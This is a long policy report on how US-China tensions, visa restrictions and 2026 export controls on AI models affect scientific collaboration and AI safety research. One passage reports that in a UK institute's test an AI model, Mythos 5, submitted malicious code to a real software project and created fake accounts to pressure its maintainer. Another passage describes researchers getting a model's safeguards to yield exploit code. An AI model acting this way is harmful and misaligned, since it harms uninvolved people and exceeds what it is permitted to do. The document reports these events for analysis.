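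Measuring the change in percentage points may exaggerate the effect of the tensions. The study's averages imply that American papers received about 21 per cent of Chinese references and British papers about 5 per cent. If Chinese authors had replaced 5 per cent of each with Chinese papers as Chinese science improved, the American share would have fallen by about 1 point and the British share by about a quarter of a point. That difference would appear in the study as an effect of politics. But the two shares moved in parallel until 2016 and then diverged abruptly, which a gradual improvement in Chinese science would not easily explain.

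The change did not clearly harm Chinese research. Flynn and colleagues compared Chinese scientists who had mostly built on American work with others who had mostly built on British work, and found little or no difference in their output up to 2019. Aghion and colleagues found harm because they studied scientists who had co-authored papers with Americans. They also had two more years of data. Experienced co-authors are harder to replace than American papers, because scientists can often find the same knowledge elsewhere.

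### Scientists in the United States

Flynn et al. found that ethnically Chinese researchers in the United States published 8 to 11 per cent less after 2016 than similar colleagues, and were 10 per cent more likely to stop publishing. An earlier version of the paper estimated a 2 to 6 per cent fall in output. That version covered people who had published between 2008 and 2012, and the revision added many who started later. The larger effect could mean that younger researchers were affected more, or that the result depends on who is in the sample.

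Jia, Roberts and colleagues (2024) examined the NIH investigations in *The impact of US-China tensions on US science*. They used records of more than 113,000 US scientists from 2015 to 2021 to compare those who had worked with partners in China with those whose foreign partners were elsewhere. The citation impact of the first group fell by 10 per cent, according to ABC 17 News. The decline was greatest in fields with the most NIH funding and the most collaboration with China. In the more affected fields, both countries published less in 2019 and 2020 relative to the rest of the world, according to Stanford SCCEI's *What Is the Impact of U.S.-China Tensions on U.S. Science?*. That could reflect research lost in both countries, growth elsewhere or, in 2020, the pandemic's effect on medical research.

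*Pivoting as an Adaptive Strategy to Geopolitical Tensions in U.S. Science* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2026) is the most relevant study for computing. It matched 6,926 US-based scientists who had written at least three papers with Chinese co-authors between 2009 and 2013 with 13,685 whose foreign collaborators were all from other countries. By the end of 2021, 8 per cent of the first group had stopped publishing, compared with 5 per cent of the second. The exits were concentrated in engineering and computing, and in mathematics and physical sciences. People of Asian descent made up 56 per cent of the China-linked group but 64 per cent of those who stopped.

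The China-linked scientists also received 17.5 per cent less federal funding a year and were more likely to change topic. Gang Chen of MIT, for example, moved from semiconductors to fluid dynamics. Li and colleagues found that scientists who changed topic lost less funding on average, but this did not hold for scientists of Asian descent, junior scientists or those in the fields with the most exits. The scientists who changed topic may have been those best able to win grants anyway.

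Some computing researchers who stopped publishing may have continued their research at AI companies, which were hiring heavily in these years and publish only some of their work. The comparison group had the same opportunities, but scientists with Chinese partners may have had more reason to leave jobs that depended on federal grants. The earlier version of Flynn and colleagues' study found that ethnically Chinese researchers in US engineering and computing published more after 2016. Both results could be true if more people left the field while those who stayed became more productive.

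Xie and colleagues surveyed 1,304 scientists of Chinese descent at American universities, and many had considered leaving the country or no longer applying for federal grants, ABC 17 News reported. Considering a move is much easier than making one, and frightened scientists may have been more willing to answer. But the answers are consistent with the measured falls in funding and in the number of graduates who stay.

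American scientists remained wary of partners in China after the programme ended. In *Geopolitics in the Evaluation of International Scientific Collaboration*, Furnas, Jia and colleagues (2026) showed US-based scientists and policymakers research proposals that were identical except for a key partner's location. Both groups gave less support to a proposal with a partner in China than to one with a partner in Germany, and more often attached conditions. The 7,154 scientists in the sample had published papers between 2022 and 2024, according to Stanford SCCEI's *The China Penalty Is Quietly Reshaping American Science*. Each person was randomly assigned a version, so differences between the proposals or the respondents cannot explain the result. The result held across scientific fields, so AI safety proposals would probably face the same bias.

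### What would carry over to AI safety

These studies describe three ways in which tensions can change research: scientists lose co-authors, read less of each other's work, or move.

The smallest danger for AI safety is probably that Chinese researchers will read less American work. Most papers in the field are open preprints, which a researcher in Beijing can read on the day they appear. Open access does not guarantee attention, since Chinese scientists turned away from American work they could mostly still have read. But this did little measurable harm to their output, and safety researchers are just as free to find ideas elsewhere. The risk is greater for results that companies share only privately, because researchers need personal contacts to learn of them.

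Lost co-authors matter more, because China was still the most frequent foreign partner of American safety researchers in 2022 and there were many ties to lose. The Chinese scientists in Aghion and colleagues' study were better at keeping long-standing American partners than at finding new ones, but safety research is a young field, and many of its researchers have had little time to form lasting partnerships. The damage would depend on what the American partner contributed. A Chinese group studying a small open-weight model could replace a co-author fairly easily, but a group that relied on an American laboratory for computing power or access to a closed model could not.

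The prosecutions and the NIH investigations had such force largely because universities and scientists depended on federal grants. American safety researchers may be less exposed to this pressure, since private donors and AI companies pay for much of their work. Companies have their own reasons to be cautious about Chinese partners, though, such as protecting trade secrets.

The effect on where people move is likely to carry over most directly to AI safety. Safety researchers often come from the same doctoral programmes as other AI researchers, and the students most likely to turn away from the United States were those from the best universities. Only about 600 people worked full-time on technical safety in 2025, so a few dozen students choosing Toronto or Melbourne over California could noticeably change where the work happens. Anyone could still read their papers, but they would later train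 students and build laboratories outside the United States.

Nobody has tested these predictions on safety researchers, and a direct test would be difficult. Flynn and colleagues could not examine AI separately because their matched sample of about 12,000 Chinese researchers included too few AI researchers. Safety researchers are a small part of the AI field, so a 6 per cent change in their citations would be very hard to distinguish from chance. Following individual careers would be more practical, since a few hundred CVs could show whether people trained in the United States had stayed there.

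## Visa restrictions and where researchers go

Most top Chinese AI researchers who worked in the United States in 2019 were still there about six years later. American visa rules have therefore mainly affected people who had not yet arrived. When large companies cannot get visas for the workers they want, they hire some people abroad instead. Nobody appears to have counted how many AI safety researchers depend on visas, and there is little evidence that safety jobs have left the United States because of visa restrictions.

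### Proclamation 10043

President Trump signed Proclamation 10043, *Suspension of Entry as Nonimmigrants of Certain Students and Researchers* (Executive Office of the President, 2020), on 29 May 2020, and it took effect on 1 June. It bars Chinese citizens from entering the United States on an F visa (for students) or a J visa (for exchange visitors, including many postdoctoral researchers) if they have certain links to an organisation that "implements or supports" China's military-civil fusion strategy. Past study or work at such an organisation is enough, as is current funding from it. Undergraduates, US permanent residents and people in fields that officials consider irrelevant to the strategy are exempt. The ban lasts until a president ends it, and the Biden administration kept enforcing it.

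Military-civil fusion is China's policy of sharing technology and resources between its civilian economy and its armed forces. The proclamation uses a narrower definition, covering only efforts to acquire foreign technology and divert it to the military. The State Department decides which organisations and fields the definition covers. It has named AI as one of the technologies China targets, but it had no public list of institutions when the ban began, according to Thomas (2020), *Trump Clamps Down on Chinese Grad Students and Researchers*. Three years later, it still refused to show universities its lists of fields and organisations.

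Having studied at certain universities can be enough for a visa refusal. A refusal note quoted in *Students hit out at US visa refusals*, a report in the Chinese state newspaper China Daily, gave the reason as "attendance at Harbin Institute of Technology". The University of Massachusetts (2020) advises that the ban is most likely to affect people from the Seven Sons, the universities under China's industry ministry, and people with Chinese government scholarships. Officials could apply the ban much more widely. Burke (2021), in *Trump-Era Policies Toward Chinese STEM Talent*, argues that all or nearly all major Chinese universities have some role in military-civil fusion.

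The ban can also interrupt a degree. The PIE News' *Trump decree affecting Chinese student visas* (2023) describes a fifth-year doctoral student who worked on AI in transport and had lived in the United States since 2018. She visited her family in China, could not get a visa to return and had to continue her doctorate remotely.

The ban does not cover work visas. A Beihang graduate who cannot enter the United States for a doctorate at Berkeley could in principle still take a job at an AI company in San Francisco.

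### Does it block a fifth of Chinese students?

Consular officers refused 1,964 visas under the proclamation in fiscal year 2021, and 47 people later overcame the refusal. Officials had also revoked about 1,000 visas by autumn 2020. The immigration law firm Law and Border notes that the statistics for fiscal 2022 obscure the number of refusals, so the 2021 figure is the best available.

Zwetsloot, Weinstein and Fedasiuk (2021) made a much larger estimate in *Assessing the Scope of U.S. Visa Restrictions on Chinese Students*, published by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. They estimated that the ban could block more than one-fifth of new Chinese enrolments in US graduate programmes in science, technology, engineering and mathematics (STEM). They assumed that officials would mainly target 11 civilian universities, the Seven Sons and four others on the Entity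 List. Using the universities' employment reports, they calculated that 2,847 graduates went straight on to study in the United States in 2019.

This number left out people who had worked first, or whom officials might bar because of an employer or a scholarship. Zwetsloot and colleagues therefore settled on 3,000 to 5,000 a year, the range that unnamed officials had given to reporters. They compared it with an estimated 18,732 Chinese students who started STEM graduate programmes in autumn 2019:

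3,000 ÷ 18,732 = 16%

5,000 ÷ 18,732 = 27%

The middle of the range is 21 per cent. Zwetsloot and colleagues call this a low-confidence estimate, and their data give two further reasons for caution.

Four of the 11 universities did not report how many graduates went to the United States. The study assumed that 32 per cent of their graduates who went abroad went there, the average at the other seven. The four supply 1,353 of the 2,847 students, nearly half. More than half of those 1,353 come from Nanjing University of Aeronautics and Astronautics, which reported that 31 per cent of its graduates had gone abroad, more than twice the share at any of the others.

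The calculation also divides students in all subjects by students in STEM alone. About three-quarters of the students from these universities were probably taking master's degrees, and fewer than half of all Chinese master's students in the United States study STEM. The share is surely higher among graduates of technical universities, but nobody knows by how much. If 60 per cent of the master's students and 95 per cent of the roughly 820 doctoral students were in STEM, the 11 universities would have sent about 2,000 STEM students, or 11 per cent of the total.

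The one-fifth estimate is meant to exceed the number of refusals, because it includes people who don't apply because they expect to be turned down. The State Department told universities that the ban affected less than 1 per cent of graduate students applying for visas. That figure leaves out people who never applied, and it may also be a share of applicants from every country. The ban seems to have turned away about 2,000 people in its first full fiscal year and discouraged an unknown number of others. The one-fifth estimate was a forecast, and no later study appears to have tested it.

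### US rules in 2025 and 2026

In May 2025 the Trump administration paused student visa interviews and announced plans to revoke the visas of Chinese students, including those in "critical" fields. FDD (2025), a Washington think tank, pointed out that the administration did not say which fields counted as critical. Niskanen Center's *How will revoking Chinese student visas actually work* estimated that a definition covering all 18 technologies on an official list could affect more than 100,000 students from mainland China and Hong Kong. Revocations on that scale did not follow. Interviews resumed in June, and in August Trump said he would welcome 600,000 Chinese students.

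The biggest change for employers was a new fee for the H-1B, the main US visa for foreign professionals. From 21 September 2025, employers had to pay $100,000 with certain new petitions, according to the State Department's *Restriction on Entry of Certain Nonimmigrant Workers*. The fee generally applied only to people who needed a visa from a consulate abroad, as Barnes & Thornburg's *First Circuit Denies Government's Request to Stay Decision* explains. An AI company could avoid the fee by hiring a foreign student who had just finished a doctorate at Stanford, but it would have to pay for a similar graduate living in Oxford.

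Courts disagreed about whether the $100,000 H-1B visa fee was legal. In December 2025 a judge in Washington, D.C., upheld it, rejecting a challenge from the US Chamber of Commerce and the Association of American Universities (Fragomen, a law firm). In June 2026 Judge Leo Sorokin in Massachusetts struck it down in a case brought by 20 states (CBS News, *Judge voids Trump's $100,000 fee for new H-1B visas*, 2026). He held that it was an unauthorised tax and that the government had not followed proper rulemaking procedure (National Law Review's summary of the litigation). On 24 July an appeals court refused to suspend his ruling (Raymond, *Appeals court rejects Trump bid to halt $100,000 H-1B visa fee ruling*, 2026). Four days later the immigration service said it would not collect the fee for now (VisaServe, *The $100,000 H-1B Fee Is Blocked Again*).

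In August the Trump administration proposed a regular H-1B visa fee of $103,265 (Stoddard, *Trump administration proposes over $103K fee for new H-1B worker visas*, 2026). In September Trump extended the original fee to 21 September 2027 (The New Indian Express, *Trump extends H-1B fee amid push to restrict foreign hiring*, 2026). *Trump Enacts New Immigration Policies Against H-1B Visa Holders* (Anderson, 2026) describes the renewed fee as blocked in court.

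| Rule | Last reported status in 2026 |
|---|---|
| Proclamation 10043 | In force |
| $100,000 H-1B fee | Extended on paper; a court has blocked collection |
| $103,265 H-1B fee | Proposed in August |
| H-1B lottery that favours higher-paid jobs | In force |
| Expanded travel ban on citizens of certain countries | In force since 1 January |
| Fixed stays of up to four years for students and exchange visitors | A court blocked it on 14 September |
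| Fee for work permits after graduation | Proposed in October |

Morgan Lewis' *Year-End Immigration Alerts* (2025) describes the new H-1B lottery and the expanded travel ban, which covers nearly 40 countries, including Iran and Nigeria but not China or India. The lottery gives a well-paid engineer at an AI company better odds than a junior researcher on a modest salary. Universities and many non-profit research organisations can apply for H-1Bs outside the lottery.

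Foreign students can currently stay for as long as their studies last (George Mason University, *Federal Court Blocks Implementation of Fixed Admission Rule* (2026)). The blocked rule would have admitted them for at most four years, after which they would have had to apply for an extension (Ogletree Deakins (2026)). Most doctorates in the United States take five or six years, so nearly every foreign doctoral student would have needed an extension. When the first Trump administration proposed a similar limit in 2020, the immigration service took an average of five and a half months to process an extension application.

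The proposed fee on Optional Practical Training work permits may matter most for research careers. The program allows foreign graduates to work in their field for a year, or three years if they studied STEM. According to the University of Nebraska–Lincoln's *U.S. Immigration Policy & Regulatory Updates* (2026), universities would pay $70,000 for each initial permit and $30,000 for each extension. The H-1B fee mostly spared graduates already in the country, but this one would apply directly to them. Few universities would pay the combined $100,000 for a former student to work elsewhere for three years.

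### Did researchers leave?

The best-known figures on where AI researchers come from and work are in the Global AI Talent Tracker by MacroPolo, a think tank at the Paulson Institute in Chicago. The tracker covers researchers with papers accepted at NeurIPS, who MacroPolo reckoned were roughly the top fifth of the field. For 2019, MacroPolo randomly sampled 175 papers with 675 authors, and it repeated the exercise for the 2022 conference. It treated the country of a researcher's first degree as their country of origin.

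| Top AI researchers | 2019 | 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| First degree in China | 29% | 47% |
| First degree in the United States | 20% | 18% |
| Working in the United States | 59% | 42% |
| Working in China | 11% | 28% |

The share of top researchers working in the United States fell from 59 to 42 per cent between 2019 and 2022, but their number probably grew. NeurIPS accepted 1,428 papers in 2019 and about 2,670 in 2022. If the number of authors grew at the same rate, then for every 59 top researchers in the United States in 2019 there were about 79 in 2022. On the same scale, the number in China rose from 11 to about 52. American institutions lost share because China's research grew so quickly. They also relied more on Chinese talent, as the share of their top researchers with first degrees from China rose from 27 to 38 per cent.

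*Have Top Chinese AI Researchers Stayed in the United States?* (Sheehan and Zhuang 2025), a Carnegie Endowment study, followed up the people in MacroPolo's first sample. Of 100 Chinese researchers who were at American universities or companies in 2019, 87 were still at an American university or company. With a sample of 100, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from 79 to 92 per cent. Burke reports a similar figure from older data, in which 90 per cent of Chinese people who earned science and engineering doctorates from 2006 to 2008 were still in the United States ten years later.

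This is good evidence against a mass departure during the China Initiative and the first years of the chip controls. It is much weaker evidence about the effect of visa rules, because everyone in the sample had already entered the country by 2019, and many had probably since become permanent residents. The sample could not include students whom the proclamation kept out in 2021, or those who chose Toronto over California, as some did between 2016 and 2019.

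Zegart and Johnston (2025), in *A Deep Peek into DeepSeek AI's Talent and Implications for US Innovation*, a Hoover Institution study, traced the careers of 201 people who had written DeepSeek's main papers. More than half had studied and worked only in China. About a quarter had spent time at an American institution, most of them briefly. China can evidently train people to build a leading model without sending them abroad, so a US visa ban would do little to stop it.

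The DeepSeek figures do not show how many Chinese researchers return from the United States, because they leave out those who stayed, such as someone who left Beijing for a doctorate at MIT and remained in Boston. DeepSeek also prefers to hire young graduates of Chinese universities, so its staff may be less international than the staff of other Chinese companies.

### What a single conference can show

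MacroPolo's results depend heavily on its choice of conference and its cutoff for inclusion. Among researchers whose papers were chosen for oral presentation, roughly the top 2 per cent of the field, 57 per cent worked in the United States in 2022 and 12 per cent in China. China's share of this group was less than half its share of the broader group. Its share would probably have been larger at a conference on computer vision, a field in which Chinese groups are especially strong.

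Counting authors instead of papers also favours countries with large research teams. For example, if American and Chinese groups each published ten papers, with three authors on each American paper and six on each Chinese one, China would have two-thirds of the "top researchers" but only half of the papers.

Conference samples also miss many people at AI companies, who publish less. A better study of visa rules would follow people admitted to American doctoral programmes or offered American jobs, and compare those who got visas with those who did not. Universities and employers have those records but rarely publish them.

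### What firms do when they cannot get visas

In *How Do Restrictions on High-Skilled Immigration Affect Offshoring?*, Britta Glennon (2024) tested whether limits on H-1B visas push jobs out of the United States. She combined visa records with confidential government surveys of American multinational companies and the staff of their foreign subsidiaries.

The mechanism she studied works in four steps:

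1. A company wants to hire a foreign engineer in the United States, but the government caps the number of new H-1B visas and the company does not get one.
2. The company can hire an American, leave the job unfilled or have someone do the work abroad. If Americans with the right skills are scarce, the work may go abroad.
3. A company with a foreign subsidiary can add the job there quite cheaply. A company without one has to open an office first, which makes sense only if it expects to need many people.
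4. The company chooses a country that has many workers with the same skills, or one that will readily admit the person it wanted in the first place.

Glennon tested this in two ways. The first used the 2004 drop in the annual H-1B cap, from 195,000 visas to 65,000. Companies that had relied heavily on H-1B workers expanded more abroad than companies that had relied on them less. But companies with many Indian engineers might have been expanding in India anyway, because the Indian software industry was growing quickly.

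Her second test addressed that objection. In 2007 and 2008 the government received far more applications than it had visas, and chose among them by lottery. Suppose two similar companies each applied for 100 visas, and one got 60 while the other got 50. That difference would be due to luck, so if the second company then hired more people abroad than the first, having fewer visas was probably the reason.

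Glennon found that companies hired about four extra people abroad for every ten visas they were refused, and that the most international companies hired about nine. Companies also opened subsidiaries in more countries. Growth abroad was greatest in India and China, which have many skilled workers, and in Canada, which is close and has looser immigration rules. Jobs in research and development were especially likely to move.

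This is some of the strongest evidence of displacement from any restriction, because a lottery allows a fairer comparison than most policies do. The 0.6 of a job per refusal that did not move abroad isn't necessarily lost, since the company may have hired an American or the worker may have joined another employer. The study covers multinational companies and many kinds of skilled work, so it does not show what a university or a small research group would do.

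The rules of 2025 and 2026 are a new test. Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump Extends $100,000 H-1B Visa Fee For Another Year* (2026) reports that H-1B registrations by large IT outsourcing companies fell by 92 per cent. These companies have very large offices in India, so Glennon's results suggest that much of the work will be done there. The fee and the new lottery arrived within months of each other, so it will be hard to tell which caused the fall. Neither would have much effect on an AI company that already pays its researchers several hundred thousand dollars a year.

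### Rules that attract or hold researchers

Other governments have tried to recruit the people American rules deter. Britain's Global Talent visa does not require a job offer. Applicants need a major prize or an endorsement from a body such as the Royal Society, and many researchers can settle permanently after three years. In 2025 a five-year visa cost about £5,900 including the health surcharge. That is a small fraction of the American fee, although researchers often have to pay it themselves.

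Canada has tried to recruit people already in the United States. In July 2023 it offered work permits of up to three years to 10,000 H-1B holders, and applications reached the limit within two days. That speed shows that many people wanted an alternative, though some probably wanted the permit only as a backup. In November 2025 the Canadian government promised a faster route for H-1B holders and C$1.7 billion to recruit more than 1,000 researchers from abroad.

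China has spent years recruiting established scientists through programmes such as Thousand Talents, which offered money and laboratories. In October 2025 it also introduced a K visa for young science and technology graduates, who can apply without an invitation from an employer or host. The visa is more likely to appeal to graduates from other developing countries than to Chinese researchers in California, who don't need a visa to go home if they have kept their citizenship.

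China also discourages some of its researchers from leaving. In March 2025 the Wall Street Journal reported that officials had told leading AI entrepreneurs and researchers to avoid travelling to the United States, out of concern that the travellers might reveal confidential information or be detained. According to the report, this was guidance and not a formal ban, but those who travelled had to report their plans beforehand and brief officials when they returned. The Information reported the same month that some DeepSeek employees had handed over their passports.

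Both reports rely on unnamed sources, and neither includes a count of the people affected. China's limits make the effect of American visa rules harder to measure, because a Chinese researcher's absence from a San Francisco workshop could be due to a refused visa, official advice at home or a good job in China. Even if the United States admitted more Chinese AI researchers, those at China's leading companies might still be unable to leave.

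### AI safety's dependence on foreign researchers

MacroPolo's data suggest that American AI safety research relies heavily on people from abroad. In 2022, 63 per cent of top AI researchers at US institutions had earned their first degree in another country. The share could be similar in safety research, which draws on the same doctoral programmes. Many of these foreign-educated researchers will have become citizens or permanent residents, whom visa rules do not affect. Safety research has a strong community in Britain and other English-speaking countries, so it may depend less on Chinese graduates than AI research as a whole does.

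Among the field's employers, fellowships are the most vulnerable to visa delays. Programmes such as MATS, which pairs new researchers with experienced mentors in Berkeley, typically last a few months, so a visa that arrives three months late is useless. MATS has also hosted researchers in London, which gives it somewhere to place people who can't enter the United States. But many mentors live in London, so hosting researchers there is not evidence that visas caused a move.

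University groups are most exposed to Proclamation 10043 because it applies to F and J visas, which doctoral students and visiting researchers usually use. Beihang University and the Harbin Institute of Technology, whose graduates are among the most likely to be refused visas, both have researchers working on the reliability of AI models. A group in Berkeley could still write papers with these researchers remotely, but could not easily train them or later hire them as postdocs.

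Large AI companies can respond to visa restrictions as the multinationals in Glennon's study did, by hiring abroad. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all have staff in London and Zurich, and could offer a safety researcher a post there instead of in San Francisco. They have other reasons to be in those cities, such as local universities and customers. No company appears to have said that it moved safety posts abroad because of visas.

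Small non-profits have fewer choices than large companies. A ten-person group whose only office is in Berkeley cannot place a researcher in a subsidiary abroad, and a $100,000 visa fee could be as much as a junior researcher's annual salary. The group could employ someone remotely, since a researcher can test an open-weight model from almost anywhere, but otherwise it would have to turn the person down. The same visa rule could therefore move safety research abroad at a large company but reduce how much a small non-profit can do.

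Government testing teams depend least on visas. US federal jobs are generally open only to citizens, so tighter visa rules would hardly change who works at the American AI safety institute, though they could leave it with fewer outside experts to consult.

A visa also does not guarantee that foreign researchers can do their work. Burke reports that by early 2021, companies were commonly waiting six to eight months for a decision on whether they could share controlled technology with a foreign employee. Chinese citizens accounted for nearly half of these approvals from 2015 to 2019. In 2026, controls on AI models locked out foreign employees who already had the right to live and work in the United States.

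The clearest documented move is still the second NeurIPS site in Mexico City, which relocated a few days of meetings but no jobs. Fellowship programmes could provide much better evidence by publishing how many people they accept, how many cannot get a visa in time, and what those people do instead. The field is so small that even a few dozen cases a year would be informative.

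## Export controls on AI models in 2026

In June 2026 the US government used export controls to bar foreigners, including Anthropic's own foreign staff, from two of the company's AI models for 18 days. It is not known whether the order delayed any safety study. An informal White House request in September probably did more harm to testing abroad, because it concerned models that a British government institute would normally have examined before release. In October China proposed its own controls, which could reduce the supply of open-weight models to safety researchers in other countries.

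### Eighteen days in June

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, two versions of the same underlying model, on 9 June. Fable 5 was for general use and had strong safeguards against misuse. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to a small number of partners in Project Glasswing, its defensive cybersecurity programme. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the US government, Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), private organisations and the company's own teams together spent thousands of hours trying to break Fable 5's safeguards before the launch.

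At 5:21 p.m. Eastern time on Friday, 12 June, Anthropic received an order from Howard Lutnick, the US commerce secretary. The company now needed a licence to give any foreign national access to either model and faced "prompt criminal and civil penalties" if it disobeyed, according to the Miami Herald's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone but kept its older models available.

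Company staff and officials then held daily talks. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed an open letter asking the government to lift the order. Legion, a legal AI start-up, sued on 23 June because its developers in Canada had lost access, according to SC Magazine UK.

In a new letter on 26 June, Lutnick allowed more than 100 US institutions, their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign employees to use Mythos 5, but he did not mention Fable 5 (Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026)). On 30 June he withdrew the controls on both models, and Anthropic restored access the next day.

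Some accounts differ on the details. The law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) says Lutnick's first two letters came one week apart, but they are dated two weeks apart. IT Pro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* (2026) dates Mythos 5 to April, two months before Anthropic released it. SC Magazine UK links the return of Fable 5 to a new system for verifying nationality. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) mentions no such system, and the company no longer needed one after Lutnick withdrew the order.

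### How the order reached foreigners in California

The Commerce Department acted through an "is informed" letter, a private notice to one company that it needs a licence for particular exports. Officials can send one without first publishing a rule. According to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026), they have often used such letters to stop chip sales to particular Chinese buyers, and public restrictions have often followed. The letter Nvidia received in August 2022 fits that pattern. The letter to Anthropic was far broader because it covered every foreigner in the world.

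The letter also covered deemed exports, so it applied inside the United States. A British researcher at Anthropic's San Francisco office needed a licence to use Fable 5, but an American colleague there did not. BIS normally exempts permanent residents from its deemed export rule, but Anthropic's statement mentioned no exemption. Reuters reported that the letter restricted exports to all destinations, so an American working in London may have needed a licence too.

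A researcher could avoid the 2022 chip controls by moving to California, but that would not have helped under the June order. Researchers who wanted to keep working had to switch to a model the order did not cover.

### Was the order justified?

The order followed a report by Amazon researchers, who had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. They prompted the model to identify software vulnerabilities, and in one case it also wrote code showing how to exploit one. Lutnick said in his letter that officials feared military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries of concern could use the models. Semafor had also reported American concern that Anthropic had given Mythos to partners too closely linked to China, reportedly including a South Korean telecommunications company.

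Anthropic replied that the vulnerabilities were minor and that other models could find them. It said every model it tested could produce the same demonstration of an attack, including its own small Haiku 4.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7. If so, blocking Fable 5 would not have denied China this ability. Anthropic also argued that no developer can make safeguards perfect, so a government that recalled models over narrow flaws would stop nearly all new releases. It accepted that governments should be able to block unsafe models, but through a transparent process set out in law.

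Anthropic ran these comparisons itself and had a commercial interest in the results. Its case is also stronger for Fable 5 than for Mythos 5, which the company describes as better than any other model at finding and exploiting vulnerabilities. But only a few partners could use Mythos 5, so officials who distrusted one of those partners could have written a much narrower order.

The letter's legal basis was also doubtful. It relied on a power to place interim controls on emerging technologies and on a rule about goods that might reach foreign military intelligence. Most people use Claude remotely, by sending text to a server and receiving text back, so the model never leaves the company's computers. BIS had advised in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of software is not an export if no technology or source code changes hands. Mayer Brown points out that Congress was considering a bill to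 give BIS power over remote access, which would hardly be necessary if BIS already had it. The firm accepts that the models' hacking abilities gave officials some factual basis for concern, but finds no precedent for a worldwide licence requirement on these grounds.

The government withdrew the order a week after Legion sued, which makes a court ruling on these questions less likely. *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (Baran, 2026) reports that the government reserved the right in its withdrawal letter to bring the controls back if Anthropic broke its promises or circumstances changed. Those promises included reporting security risks and working with the government on how to release future models.

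### What safety researchers lost

| Group | Fable 5 | Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's foreign staff | Licence needed until 30 June | Licence needed until 26 June |
| Approved US organisations | Off until 1 July | Allowed again on 26 June |
| Foreign partners in Project Glasswing | Off until 1 July | Still waiting on 30 June |
| General public | Off until 1 July | Never had access |

Between 26 and 30 June, Anthropic's foreign employees could legally use Mythos 5 but not Fable 5, the version with stronger safeguards. Anthropic did not say in either of its announcements how many employees were affected or name any study that had to stop. Many could have been affected, since American AI research relies heavily on people from abroad.

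Some of the lost work may have been on the flaw that prompted the order. Anthropic spent those two weeks training a new classifier, a smaller AI system that detects dangerous requests, to block Amazon's technique. The classifier now blocks it in more than 99 per cent of cases, but also flags more harmless coding requests. Foreign engineers without licences could not legally have tested the classifier on Fable 5 itself.

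American government testers kept working, and the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested both the old and the new safeguards. When the controls ended, Anthropic promised US agencies earlier access to important new models, technical staff to work alongside their evaluators, and a "significant compute allocation" for testing and research. If Anthropic keeps these promises, the order's most lasting effect on the field may be that more safety research takes place in or with the US government.

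The order's effect on Britain's AISI is less clear. AISI had finished testing Fable 5's safeguards before the launch, so the order did not interrupt that work. It is not established whether AISI lost access to Mythos 5 in June. iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* reports that AISI was running tests that included Mythos 5 between 25 and 28 July, so any interruption lasted at most about six weeks.

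*Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (AI Security Institute, 2026) describes how, in those July tests, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. A longer ban would have kept a foreign institute from discovering this behaviour. It would also have prevented the incident, which affected people who had nothing to do with the test, so American officials could cite it as a reason to limit who tests such models.

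The closest thing to evidence of lost research comes from cybersecurity. According to Baran, more than 100 researchers objected that the order hampered legitimate defensive work. This was a general complaint made during a campaign to lift the order, and it does not show which projects stopped or for how long.

### The White House request in September

The US government continued to influence who could use new models. On the day of Lutnick's second letter, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to a short list of government-approved partners. According to *The White House is now deciding who gets access* (Constantin, 2026), by mid-July the administration was deciding which companies could use new models from both developers.

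Anthropic launched Mythos 5.1 on 1 September without giving AISI access beforehand, the first time it had excluded the institute from pre-release testing. IT Pro, citing the Financial Times, reported that similar American organisations did get access. In its announcement, Anthropic said only that the model was available to a set of US organisations and that the company was working with the government to include more partners.

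Later that month, Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with AISI until US agencies had tested them. According to *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026), a British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg. A senior US official said the aim was to secure American systems first, and that this had been the policy for every new leading model. Yet only weeks earlier, AISI had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release. Either US agencies had already finished testing that model or the policy was newer than the official suggested.

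The request concerned Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, which Anthropic and OpenAI launched on 22 September (Kelly, *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, 2026). The US administration had reversed its position by 11 October, according to a Telegraph report cited by The Straits Times (*US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models*, 2026).

The request carried no penalties, but its timing made it potentially more damaging than the June order. An 18-day interruption takes up about 5 per cent of a year-long research project, but it would leave only three days of a three-week pre-release test. If a tester reports a problem before release, the developer can still delay the model. Anthropic had a strong reason to comply because the Commerce Department had reserved the right to reimpose the June controls.

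### China's draft controls

On 16 October 2026, China's commerce and science ministries published a draft revision of their list of technologies whose export is prohibited or restricted. The draft would add 14 technologies to the prohibited section and 26 to the restricted section. Yicai Global's *China Proposes Export Controls on 40 AI, Biomedicine, and Solar Techs* (2026) describes the revision as routine and not aimed at any particular country.

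Twenty-three of the technologies in China's draft export controls concern AI, including large language models, AI agents and computing clusters. The draft targets top-ranked models and advanced agents, according to DIGITIMES's *China's proposed AI export controls target top-ranked foundation models, advanced agents* (2026). It would also ban exports of technology for generating malicious code and restrict exports of technology for finding vulnerabilities (EconoTimes' *China Proposes AI Cyber Export Controls as GLM-5.3 Weights Go Public* (2026)). Tools for testing whether a model can hack may use similar methods, so a Chinese group might need permission to send such a tool to a colleague abroad, as American programmers once did with encryption code.

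The draft treats remote access in the opposite way from Lutnick's letter. It covers deploying restricted models on foreign servers but not access through programming interfaces, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). A researcher in Berlin could still send questions to a controlled model running in China, though her university might not be able to get a copy to run itself.

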